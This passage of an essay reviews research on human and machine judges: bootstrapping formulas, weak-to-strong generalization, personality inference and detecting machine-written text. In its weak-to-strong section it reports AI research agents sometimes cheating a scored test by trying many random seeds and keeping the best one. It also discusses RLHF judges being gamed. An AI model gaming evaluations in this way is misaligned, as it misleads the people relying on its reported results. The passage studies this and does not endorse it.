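With b = 1 and σ = 2, one judge has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging ten judges reduces it to 1.4 and averaging a hundred to 1.04, but no number of judges brings it below 1.

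Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula's 0.31. A formula fitted to this average scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could add little, and it lost the valid information that a sum couldn't capture. Goldberg recommends pooling the judges where accuracy matters most. But pooling requires every psychologist to read every new profile, which isn't necessary once a formula has been fitted to their ratings.

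The best weighted sum of the scores would have reached 0.46. The psychologists' average fell well short of this, largely because of how they weighted the scores. Averaging raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had made different weighting mistakes, averaging all 29 should have cancelled most of them out and brought G close to 1. So the psychologists probably shared many mistaken ideas about what the scores meant.

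A formula that used the diagnoses did much better, with an accuracy of 0.44. It added three of the scores and subtracted two others. When the real outcomes are available, it makes more sense to fit a formula to them than to anyone's opinion. Goldberg proposed bootstrapping only for cases where no such outcomes are available, and a developer who trains a reward model on people's preferences is in the same situation.

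In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan raised doubts about how much of the psychologists' skill these formulas had captured. They gave the MMPI scores weights of random size but with the right signs. These random formulas had an average accuracy of 0.30, almost as good as the formulas fitted to the psychologists, which averaged 0.31. Equal weights did better than either, at 0.34. So it may be enough to know which scores count towards psychosis and which count against it, and to add them up the same way every time.

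### The wider record of formulas and experts

By 1970 psychologists had been arguing for years about *clinical* and *mechanical* prediction. In clinical prediction an expert combines the evidence in their head, while in mechanical prediction a fixed rule, usually fitted to past outcomes, combines it. Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two in a 1954 book. The statistical method was at least as good in all but one, which he counted as a win for the clinicians but which later turned out to be a tie. In several of the studies, the clinicians even had information that the formula lacked.

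The largest review, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, compared mechanical and clinical prediction across 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies the two were about equal. More experienced judges did no better against the formulas.

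The usual reply is that experts notice rare facts that settle a case. Meehl's own example is a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula may be very accurate, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. No formula can list every such fact in advance.

A rare, decisive fact is a good reason to let people overrule a formula, but only if they can recognise one. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Rare facts also have little effect on average accuracy. If a decisive fact turns up in one case in a hundred, an expert who always spots it can gain at most one percentage point over the formula. That point could still matter a great deal if mistakes in those cases are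 fatal.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The 2008 published version counts 249 tasks.) The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of bootstrapping formulas fitted to their judgements was 0.64. The formulas' accuracy was estimated with the lens model equation, not tested on new cases, so it is probably somewhat overestimated.

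The formulas' advantage depended heavily on who was judging:

| Judges | Accuracy of judges | Accuracy of their formulas | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The experts' formulas were barely more accurate than the experts themselves. The high value of C suggests that experts use valid information that a weighted sum leaves out, so the formula loses about as much accuracy by omitting that information as it gains by removing their inconsistency. This supports the broken-leg argument, although only 27 of the tasks involved experts. The experts had less predictable tasks, so the table is not evidence that novices are better judges. After allowing for this difference, Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on accuracy.

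The formulas' lead was also smaller when people had to find the cues themselves (0.05) than when researchers gave them a list of values (0.10). Most AI output is like the first case. Somebody has to read an essay, for example, before there are any scores to add up.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Language models can now do the reading as well, and they can learn from millions of examples. A model that learns by imitation may also remove its teachers' noise, much as Goldberg's formulas did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models received each game as a string of text, without a picture of the board, the rules or any indication of which moves were good.

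A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, as did one trained on games by players rated up to 1300. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them.

The models played this well only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks an option other than its most probable one. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while 30% make one mistake and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these habits perfectly also plays the best move 40% of the time. Its results are then an average of the players' results, which Zhang and colleagues prove can't beat those of the best player. With the temperature close to zero, the model in effect takes a vote among the players and always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one.

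Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. Winning chances rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions, where a weak player might have made a losing mistake.

A vote also makes popular mistakes more frequent. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. This may be why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 play like players rated 1500 who make random slips, but that slips alone don't explain why players rated 1500 are weaker than those above them. Consistent with this, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the higher-rated group's games. However, all of their models were small and played without being given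 the board position, so 1500 may be close to the best that such a model can do.

They also say that their experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends the idea to models that learn each subject from the people who know it best, or that combine knowledge from several experts. Such a model can outperform each of its teachers overall without being better than a specialist in the specialist's own subject. Removing noise still requires, as it did in Goldberg's time, that the teachers' errors be uncorrelated.

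### Weak teachers and strong students

Goldberg's formulas contained only the psychologists' habits. A large language model has already learned a great deal from other text before it is trained on anyone's labels, and it may use this knowledge to correct mistakes in the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people.

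They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student with correct answers − weak teacher).

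If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its answers 75%, and the same student trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

The students almost always beat their teachers. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 to classify texts, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. The student recovered nearly 80% after the researchers changed the training to reward confident predictions even where they contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% with teachers closer to their own level.

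Results were worst when the student was a reward model, which usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "correct" answers for this task were labellers' choices, so even a PGR of 1 would have shown agreement with people rather than accuracy.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teacher on more questions than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must be repeating the teacher's error on at least 15%. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It attributes the main limits to the weak teacher and the training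 objective, and advises against training for too long.

Larger student models copied fewer errors, which is encouraging, but it may be harder for a model to outperform its teacher when the teacher is a person rather than a small model. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's. Their training data also contains many correct human answers to the kinds of question in these tests, but it would contain none for a problem that no person can solve.

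In 2026 AI agents made much more progress on the problem than people had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own prediction, giving the prediction more weight where the teacher seems unreliable.

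But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which a computer calculated from the correct answers. A developer without a criterion would lack this feedback. The agents used it to search for methods that worked on that particular test, and sometimes to cheat, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best.

Tests on other material are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code. Wen and colleagues report that another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code. They also tried one method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's preference data and training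 system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

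## Inferring personality from Facebook Likes and from text

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, the *Big Five*: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). They mostly measure the traits with questionnaires, in which people say how well statements such as "gets nervous easily" describe them. These self-reports give researchers a criterion that doesn't come from the judge they are testing, and they are plentiful because people like taking personality tests online. Researchers can therefore train a computer to judge personality using the criterion itself, whereas most of Goldberg's formulas were fitted only to a psychologist's opinions.

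### Likes against friends

The best-known comparison is by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. Their 86,220 volunteers had each answered a 100-item questionnaire about themselves. A computer model predicted the volunteers' traits from their Facebook Likes, the articles, videos, artists and other things they had clicked to show approval. The model used regression, as Goldberg had, to give each Like a weight for each trait, then added up the weights of everything a person had liked. The human judges were the volunteers' Facebook friends, including relatives and spouses, who filled in a 10-item questionnaire about them.

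The computer's judgements correlated with the self-reports at 0.56, and the friends' judgements at 0.49. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of scores have in common, which is 31% for the computer and 24% for the friends, so both leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The computer's correlation is still high for this kind of data. In 2013, Kosinski and others predicted the same five traits from the Likes of over 58,000 people, and *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives their correlations as 0.29 to 0.43.

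How well the computer did against a person depended on how many Likes it had and how close the person was to the volunteer. Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* gives the number of Likes at which the computer became more accurate:

| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Family member | 150 |
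| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes at the time, so for a typical user the computer would judge more accurately than a sibling but less accurately than a spouse. The table gives no sign of human accuracy levelling off either, since the judges who knew the volunteer better were harder to beat. Spouses may owe some of their advantage to having heard how their partners see themselves, because the judgements were scored against the volunteers' own descriptions.

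Youyou and colleagues give two main reasons for the computer's lead. The computer can store and use far more information than a person can, and it weights that information by calculation, while people tend to give too much weight to one or two examples or to reason badly. For example, a friend who remembers one spectacular party may overrate someone's extraversion for years. A regression also avoids the inconsistent weighting that made Goldberg's psychologists less accurate. Youyou and colleagues concede that people may still be better at judging traits that leave no digital trace or depend on "subtle cognition".

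The computer models also agreed with one another more closely than human judges did. We would expect this of judges with little noise, but it isn't separate evidence of accuracy. A colleague and a sister see different sides of a person, so they may disagree partly because each knows things the other doesn't.

### Self-report as a criterion

The computer had an advantage over the friends because it was trained on thousands of self-reports and then scored on how well it predicted more of them. Suppose that many untidy people describe themselves as well organised. A regression trained on their answers learns to predict that description and is marked right, while a flatmate who accurately rates them as untidy is marked wrong. Testing the regression on new people doesn't remove this advantage, since they will flatter themselves in the same way. The friends had no examples to learn from and weren't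 asked to guess how the volunteers would describe themselves. A fairer comparison would first show the friends some profiles with the self-reported scores.

The friends' questionnaire was also ten times shorter than the volunteers', with only two questions per trait. Short questionnaires are noisy, and a small amount of noise could produce a gap of this size. If the true correlation for friends' judgements were 0.56, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.77 would lower it to 0.49 (0.56 × √0.77).

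Self-reports are only one source of evidence about personality. W. W. Norton's *PERSONALITY DATA*, an extract from a psychology textbook, lists four kinds of evidence, all imperfect: what people say about themselves, what their acquaintances say about them, how their lives are going, and what they do when observed. It makes sense to ask people about themselves because they have access to their own thoughts and intentions, but they may not know how they come across. The same textbook's chapter on *THE ACCURACY OF PERSONALITY JUDGMENT* recommends gathering all the evidence that bears on whether a judgement is valid and accepting that the result will remain uncertain. By this standard, friends' ratings are also evidence about personality, and treating the self-report as the truth means assuming that the friends are wrong whenever the two conflict.

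Youyou and colleagues went beyond self-reports by using the judgements to predict outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgements were better predictors than the friends', and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own personality scores. This is probably the strongest evidence in the study, because a computer that had only learned how people flatter themselves would have had no obvious way to do this.

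Its weakness is that Likes also contain a lot of information about a person's life other than their personality. If people who like a left-wing newspaper tend to be high in openness, the regression will use that Like to estimate openness. The estimate will then predict political attitudes partly because it is based on one. A friend's answers to ten questions about someone's character contain much less of this other information. The computer may well have more information about the volunteers than their friends' questionnaires provide, without being better at judging their personality.

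### Why pooled studies favour people

By contrast, *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), a later review, found that human judgements of personality correlated more strongly with self-reports than computer judgements did. It pooled the human and computer studies separately. The human studies covered 24,124 people in 30 samples, and their correlations across the five traits ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. For computers, the combined correlation was 0.30, based on 534 results from 42 studies.

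The two findings are compatible. The average for many computer systems can be far below the best of them. For example, if one system reaches 0.56 and nine others reach 0.27, the average is 0.30. The computer studies drew on posts, videos, smartphone records and other material, some of which may contain few clues to personality. Youyou and colleagues, by contrast, tested one method on one rich source of data and trained it on an unusually large number of people.

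The pooled human and computer figures also come from different groups of volunteers. The human judges may have rated people who were easier to read, or known them especially well. A head-to-head comparison avoids this by having both judges assess the same volunteers. Youyou and colleagues did this, but the friends relied on memory and the computer on Likes. Their study therefore compares two whole ways of finding out about a person, and we can't tell from it whether a human or a computer would make better use of a list of Likes.

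Some published results for computers may also overstate their accuracy. In *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 studies of inferring consumers' personalities and tailoring advertisements to them. They conclude that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. A study's reported accuracy depended more on its rigour than on the type of model or data. After they allowed for flaws in design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process, from digital traces to tailored advertisement, was close to zero.

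So the 2015 study is evidence that a computer with plenty of good data and training can predict self-reports better than friends can. Until a test shows otherwise, it is better to assume that an unfamiliar personality-scoring tool will perform close to the pooled figures.

### Language models with no special training

A regression on Likes must be trained on thousands of people who have both Likes and questionnaire scores. A language model can score personality from a person's writing without any examples of the task (*zero-shot*). It therefore lacks the regression's advantage of having been trained on questionnaire scores, although its training text presumably included a great deal about personality.

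Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users, about 3,400 words per person, in batches of 20. For each batch, the models rated the user on each personality trait from 1 to 5, and Peters and Matz averaged the ratings. The average correlation with self-report was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, compared with 0.37 for an earlier system trained specifically for this task. Far fewer than 200 updates were enough to reach most of the models' accuracy.

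For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had a friend's answers to a 10-item questionnaire. These correlated only 0.30 with the self-reports on average, so the models appeared to be as accurate as friends. But friends in the 2015 study scored 0.49, well above the models' 0.31. With 68 people, a single correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.51.

On conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' self-ratings. Peters and Matz suggest that the models may have picked up human biases about this trait. Alternatively, the friends and the models may have been right and the users wrong about themselves. The data can't settle this, because accuracy was measured only against the users' self-reports.

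Some errors didn't show up in the correlations. Both models rated users as less conscientious and agreeable, and more neurotic, than the users rated themselves. They also gave women higher scores than men for conscientiousness and extraversion, a difference absent from the self-reports. Within each sex, the models ranked people about equally well. This might not much affect a researcher looking for a link between extraversion and some other quality, but an employer who used the scores with a fixed pass mark would treat men and women differently.

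More recent results conflict. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial language models score daily video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever was on their mind. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including purpose-built computer models and ratings by people who know the person. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Results varied between models, and the average of their scores agreed best with self-reports, presumably because averaging reduces noise.

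The entries in such diaries can be short. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, which uses the same scoring approach, people spent about a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, and the average entry was 120 words.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* states that the study, which used material from more than 160 people, did not test the models against the judgements of friends or family. The models can therefore be compared with human judges only indirectly, using results from other people in other studies. Hinds and Joinson's pooled figures have the same problem.

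Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, got much worse results from interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students. The interviewees talked about recent experiences and how they coped with them, and 518 of them completed a 10-item personality questionnaire. Four language models then rated the interviewees' personalities from the transcripts. The models' scores for the five traits correlated with self-report at 0.25 at most, and their scores for single questionnaire items at 0.27 at most. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, the best agreement with self-report was a kappa of 0.11, barely better than chance.

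The models were still consistent. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on 50 of the interviews, shuffling the order of the segments, and its trait scores had a stability of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Different models also agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.54 to 0.76 depending on the trait. Checking only whether the scores were repeatable, or whether a second model confirmed them, would have made these judges look better than they were. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their agreement with one another to between 0.11 and 0.34 without consistently making them more accurate.

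One transcript suggests that a model went wrong by mistaking a busy week for a sociable character. The participant, whose self-rating for extraversion was 2.0 out of 5, described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and the model gave a rating of 4.5. Longer transcripts didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 mini did very badly with only the first 100 words, but its correlations were highest with the first 1,000 words, not with the whole interviews, which averaged nearly 3,000. Oskamp's judges also gained little from reading more about Joseph Kidd, though the model, unlike them, did benefit from the early part of the text.

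The choice of models and the editing of the transcripts may have lowered the results, but a follow-up makes it unlikely that they explain most of the failure. None of the four models was its developer's most capable. Zhu and colleagues also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts, and their software's standard list of common words includes "not", so "I'm not tidy" could have reached the models as "tidy". In the follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, including the interviewers' questions, and its best correlation was 0.16.

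They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviewees, using the interviewees' questionnaire scores as the right answers, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.72, compared with 0.25 for the same model without this training. For agreeableness it was 0.63. The model still couldn't predict openness, with correlations slightly below zero in both runs. Training on the kind of scores it has to predict can give a computer a large advantage, and the friends in the 2015 study, like the untrained model, had no such training.

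It is less clear what the trained model learned. The interviews came from five projects with different questions and different kinds of people. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, for example, a model could score well by identifying the firefighters and rating them all highly. Training and testing a model within a single group would show how much of the 0.72 depends on such differences between groups. The test set also had only about 100 people, and the correlation for extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other.

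The difference between the two zero-shot results is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues point out that Wright and colleagues used freer material than interviews about set topics. Diaries also cover several days, which may help a judge tell a passing mood from a lasting trait. The 10-item questionnaire is noisy too, but not nearly noisy enough to account for correlations of 0.16 or 0.25. Its reliability in the interview sample ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, which would cap correlations at about 0.66 and 0.83.

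### Predicting how questionnaire answers go together

Self-report is a much better criterion when the task is to predict self-reports. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (2025), Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues asked people and machines to predict how the answers to two questionnaire items would correlate, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Flattering self-descriptions do no harm here, because the judge only has to predict how answers correlate across a large population. The true correlations came from a questionnaire whose development involved about 125,000 people.

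The human judges were 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields, from graduate students to professors. Most judged about 30 of the 249 pairs. The machines were two general language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and PersonalityMap, a specialised network trained on 992,003 other pairs of items. Schoenegger and colleagues scored each judge by the average size of their errors. They also took each group's median prediction for each pair and correlated these medians with the true values.

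| Judges | Average error, individually | Correlation with the truth, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academic experts | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o had a smaller average error than about 70% of the individual experts, Claude 3 Opus than about 95%, and PersonalityMap than all of them. But pooling predictions helped people a great deal. Without pooling, the experts' predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the truth and the laypeople's 0.68. With it, both groups did better than the two general models, though the laypeople's lead was less certain. The general models gained little because their pooled predictions came from asking the same model the same thing three times, and a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

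Which judge is most accurate also depends on the measure. The experts' median had a lower average error than GPT-4o but was not reliably different from Claude 3 Opus. Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the groups when a prediction only had to fall in the correct range: below −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or above 0.1.

They suspect that the language models' predictions were close to the usual size of such correlations, while people were better at ranking them. Suppose the true values for three pairs are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. A person who predicts 0.99, 0 and −0.99 ranks them perfectly, and the predictions have a correlation of 1 with the true values, but the average error is 0.59. A machine that predicts 0, 0.15 and −0.15 has an average error of only 0.10, but a correlation of 0.5. The experts' main advantage over laypeople also seems to have been in judging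 size, as the two groups were about equally good at ranking.

A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better needs a judge that ranks them correctly, so a low average error would be a poor reason to prefer the machine. A developer deciding whether an answer is good enough to release also needs the size of the judge's estimates to be accurate. The experts' median required at least 18 experts for every pair. Few developers could afford that for each chatbot output, so a machine that beats most single experts may still be the best judge available to them.

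### Judging work that is meant to please

The personality studies could check judges against self-reports, which, whatever their faults, don't depend on the judgements of the friend or computer being tested. Researchers could therefore discover that a computer was better than friends in one study, and that a set of models was nearly useless in another, even though the models' judgements were stable and agreed with each other. A developer who has only labellers' preferences can't make either discovery. Similarly, Youyou and colleagues could not have shown that the computer was better than the friends if the friends' ratings had been their only standard.

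The large gain from training on self-reports is encouraging for judging AI output where a criterion exists, such as a proof that a computer can check. A machine judge trained on thousands of outputs with the right verdicts may learn to use clues that people miss. It may also learn to use clues that only happen to go with the right verdict in that collection, as the model in the interview study may have done with the firefighters.

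The people in these studies were also not trying to impress the judge. They pressed Like because they enjoyed a song or a film, so their Likes were useful clues to their personality. If employers began to hire people whose Likes indicated conscientiousness, applicants would soon find out which pages to like, and the Likes would become worse clues. RLHF deliberately creates this situation by training a model to satisfy a judge. Any feature the judge mistakes for quality, perhaps a confident tone or a neat list, will tend to become more common in bad answers as well as good ones. A judge that was accurate on ordinary writing may therefore be much less accurate on the trained model's output.

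## Training people to tell machine-written text from human writing

Telling machine-written text from human writing is a good task for testing whether training improves human judgement, because the researcher knows the source of each text and can correct the judges as they go. The right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as a self-description of personality does. Training can improve people's accuracy, but a few minutes of instruction help very little, and the most accurate readers are people who work with machine-written text all the time.

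### Three short lessons

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old models. In the first, 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read five passages from stories, local news or recipes, some written by people and the rest by one of the two models. The workers identified the author correctly 58% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was GPT-3.

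Many of the judges looked for the wrong things. They commented mostly on spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well, and they expected machine-written text to be clumsy. One wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer". In the GPT-3 test they judged about two-thirds of the passages to be human. They also hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was close to 0) and often cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

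Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new workers. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another practised on three passages and saw the right answer, with an explanation, after each guess. The third group saw the same three passages, each paired with a human-written or machine-written counterpart, and had to pick the machine-written one in each pair.

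Accuracy was 52% with instructions, 55% with annotated examples and 53% with paired examples. Only the annotated examples gave a statistically significant improvement, of 0.25 standard deviations, and this was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The examples got people to pay more attention to what the passages said, and the share of their comments about content doubled to 50%. They also made people more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, much more than accuracy did, just as the confidence of Oskamp's judges outgrew their accuracy about Joseph Kidd.

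However, each person saw only three examples and judged only five passages afterwards. The experiment shows that a quick lesson isn't enough, but people might still learn from longer practice.

### Feedback after every answer

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave people more practice. They had GPT-4o continue several hundred Czech texts, ranging from fiction to blogs. They showed each of 254 native speakers 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long, in which one passage was GPT-4o's continuation and the other was the original author's. A randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the others saw their results only at the end.

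The group that received feedback was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group that didn't. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from one trial to the next, while the other group showed no improvement. Because the 65.1% average includes the early trials, the feedback group was probably doing better than that by the end.

Feedback didn't change people's average confidence, but it changed which answers they were confident about. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they gave the highest confidence rating, getting less than half of those answers right. With feedback, their most confident answers were usually right.

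Several participants who received no feedback were consistently wrong, which means they could tell the two kinds of text apart but had the labels reversed. Nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern. Milička and colleagues suggest that the consistently wrong participants were following a mistaken rule, and that participants who received feedback abandoned such rules early on.

A very common mistake was to assume that the easier-to-read passage was human-written, but people found the machine's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this bias considerably but didn't eliminate it within 17 trials.

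The experiment took place in one session and used one model, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts or works on other models. Training also helps people spot fake images, and there the skill seems to last. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), half an hour of training raised analysts' accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones by 9 percentage points, from 72%. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), 342 people who had trained to spot artificial faces took another test five months later, and none of 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. But the later test used the same image generators as before, whereas readers of chatbot text encounter new models every few months.

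Weak evidence suggests that too much practice can also make people less accurate. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people judging news items without feedback became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 items and less accurate after about 30, which the paper attributes to fatigue. However, about 98% of the items were machine-written, so a reader could improve just by answering "machine" more often. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people rating at least five items each would have produced more than 5,000 ratings, and it reports 2,318.

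### A panel that was wrong once in 300 articles

Some people can tell machine-written text from human writing without training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers $2 an article to decide whether a person or a machine had written it and to explain their decision. The articles were non-fiction of up to 1,000 words, and each human article had a machine-written counterpart with the same title and subtitle.

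Four of the freelancers didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the difference. A fifth person, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all of them did well. On the first 60 articles, these five experts caught 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

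The experts then judged 240 more articles, in batches that grew harder. Some articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, and some had gone through an extra round of paraphrasing. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues asked the experts which clues they relied on, compiled the answers into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The five experts' majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

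Individually, the experts were right about 91% of the time. If five judges this good made independent errors, their majority verdict would be wrong on about two articles in 300, which is close to the panel's actual result. Goldberg's psychologists gained much less from pooling their judgements because they shared many of their mistakes. The experts here looked for different things. One noticed that the machine-written articles kept using the names Emily and Sarah, another checked whether quotations sounded like real speech, and another looked at how the article flowed.

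One expert caught 87% to 100% of the machine-written articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Nobody told the experts which answers were wrong, so nothing prompted this one to change method.

Russell and colleagues' results suggest that frequent use of chatbots makes people good at recognising machine-written text, but they come from five people, four of whom were chosen because they resembled an exceptional performer. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how accurate they were. The two results may be compatible, because a student who often asks a chatbot for facts gets less relevant practice than an editor who spends all day correcting its prose. The editor also knows who wrote each text. Although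 Russell and colleagues gave their experts no feedback, the experts had probably seen thousands of examples at work whose source they knew.

General professional experience seems to be a poor substitute for training. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of research on how well people recognise AI-generated content, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. The lecturers had read plenty of student work, but presumably without learning for certain who wrote it.

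### Readers against detectors

Russell and colleagues also ran automatic detectors on the same articles. They used two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, and Binoculars, a free method that needs no training on labelled examples. They gave GPT-4o only a prompt asking whether each article was machine-written.

| Judge | Plain GPT-4o articles caught | Disguised o1-pro articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches |
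|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average expert | 93% | 74% | 5.6% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 100% | 7% | 6.7% |

In early 2025 the best machine detector, Pangram, was right on 98% of the articles, more than the best individual expert (96%) but less than the panel of five experts (99.7%).

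The false positive rates in the last column matter in practice. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written. A reader as accurate as the average expert would catch about 43 of the 50 but would also flag about 53 of the 950 human-written ones, so most of the students accused would be innocent. The panel flagged no human-written articles, but it judged only 150 of them, so its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

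General language models have since become much better at this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a text and asked who had written it, with no special training or tools. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 from 2025 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Most of Fable's errors were on human writing that a machine had rewritten or polished. It recognised all the human prose in the sample and 96.5% of the texts written entirely by a machine, the same share as the newest version of Pangram. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents.

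Public test documents may have been in the models' training data, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on stories that appeared after training ended. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which seems to have little to gain from showing that general models can match its product.

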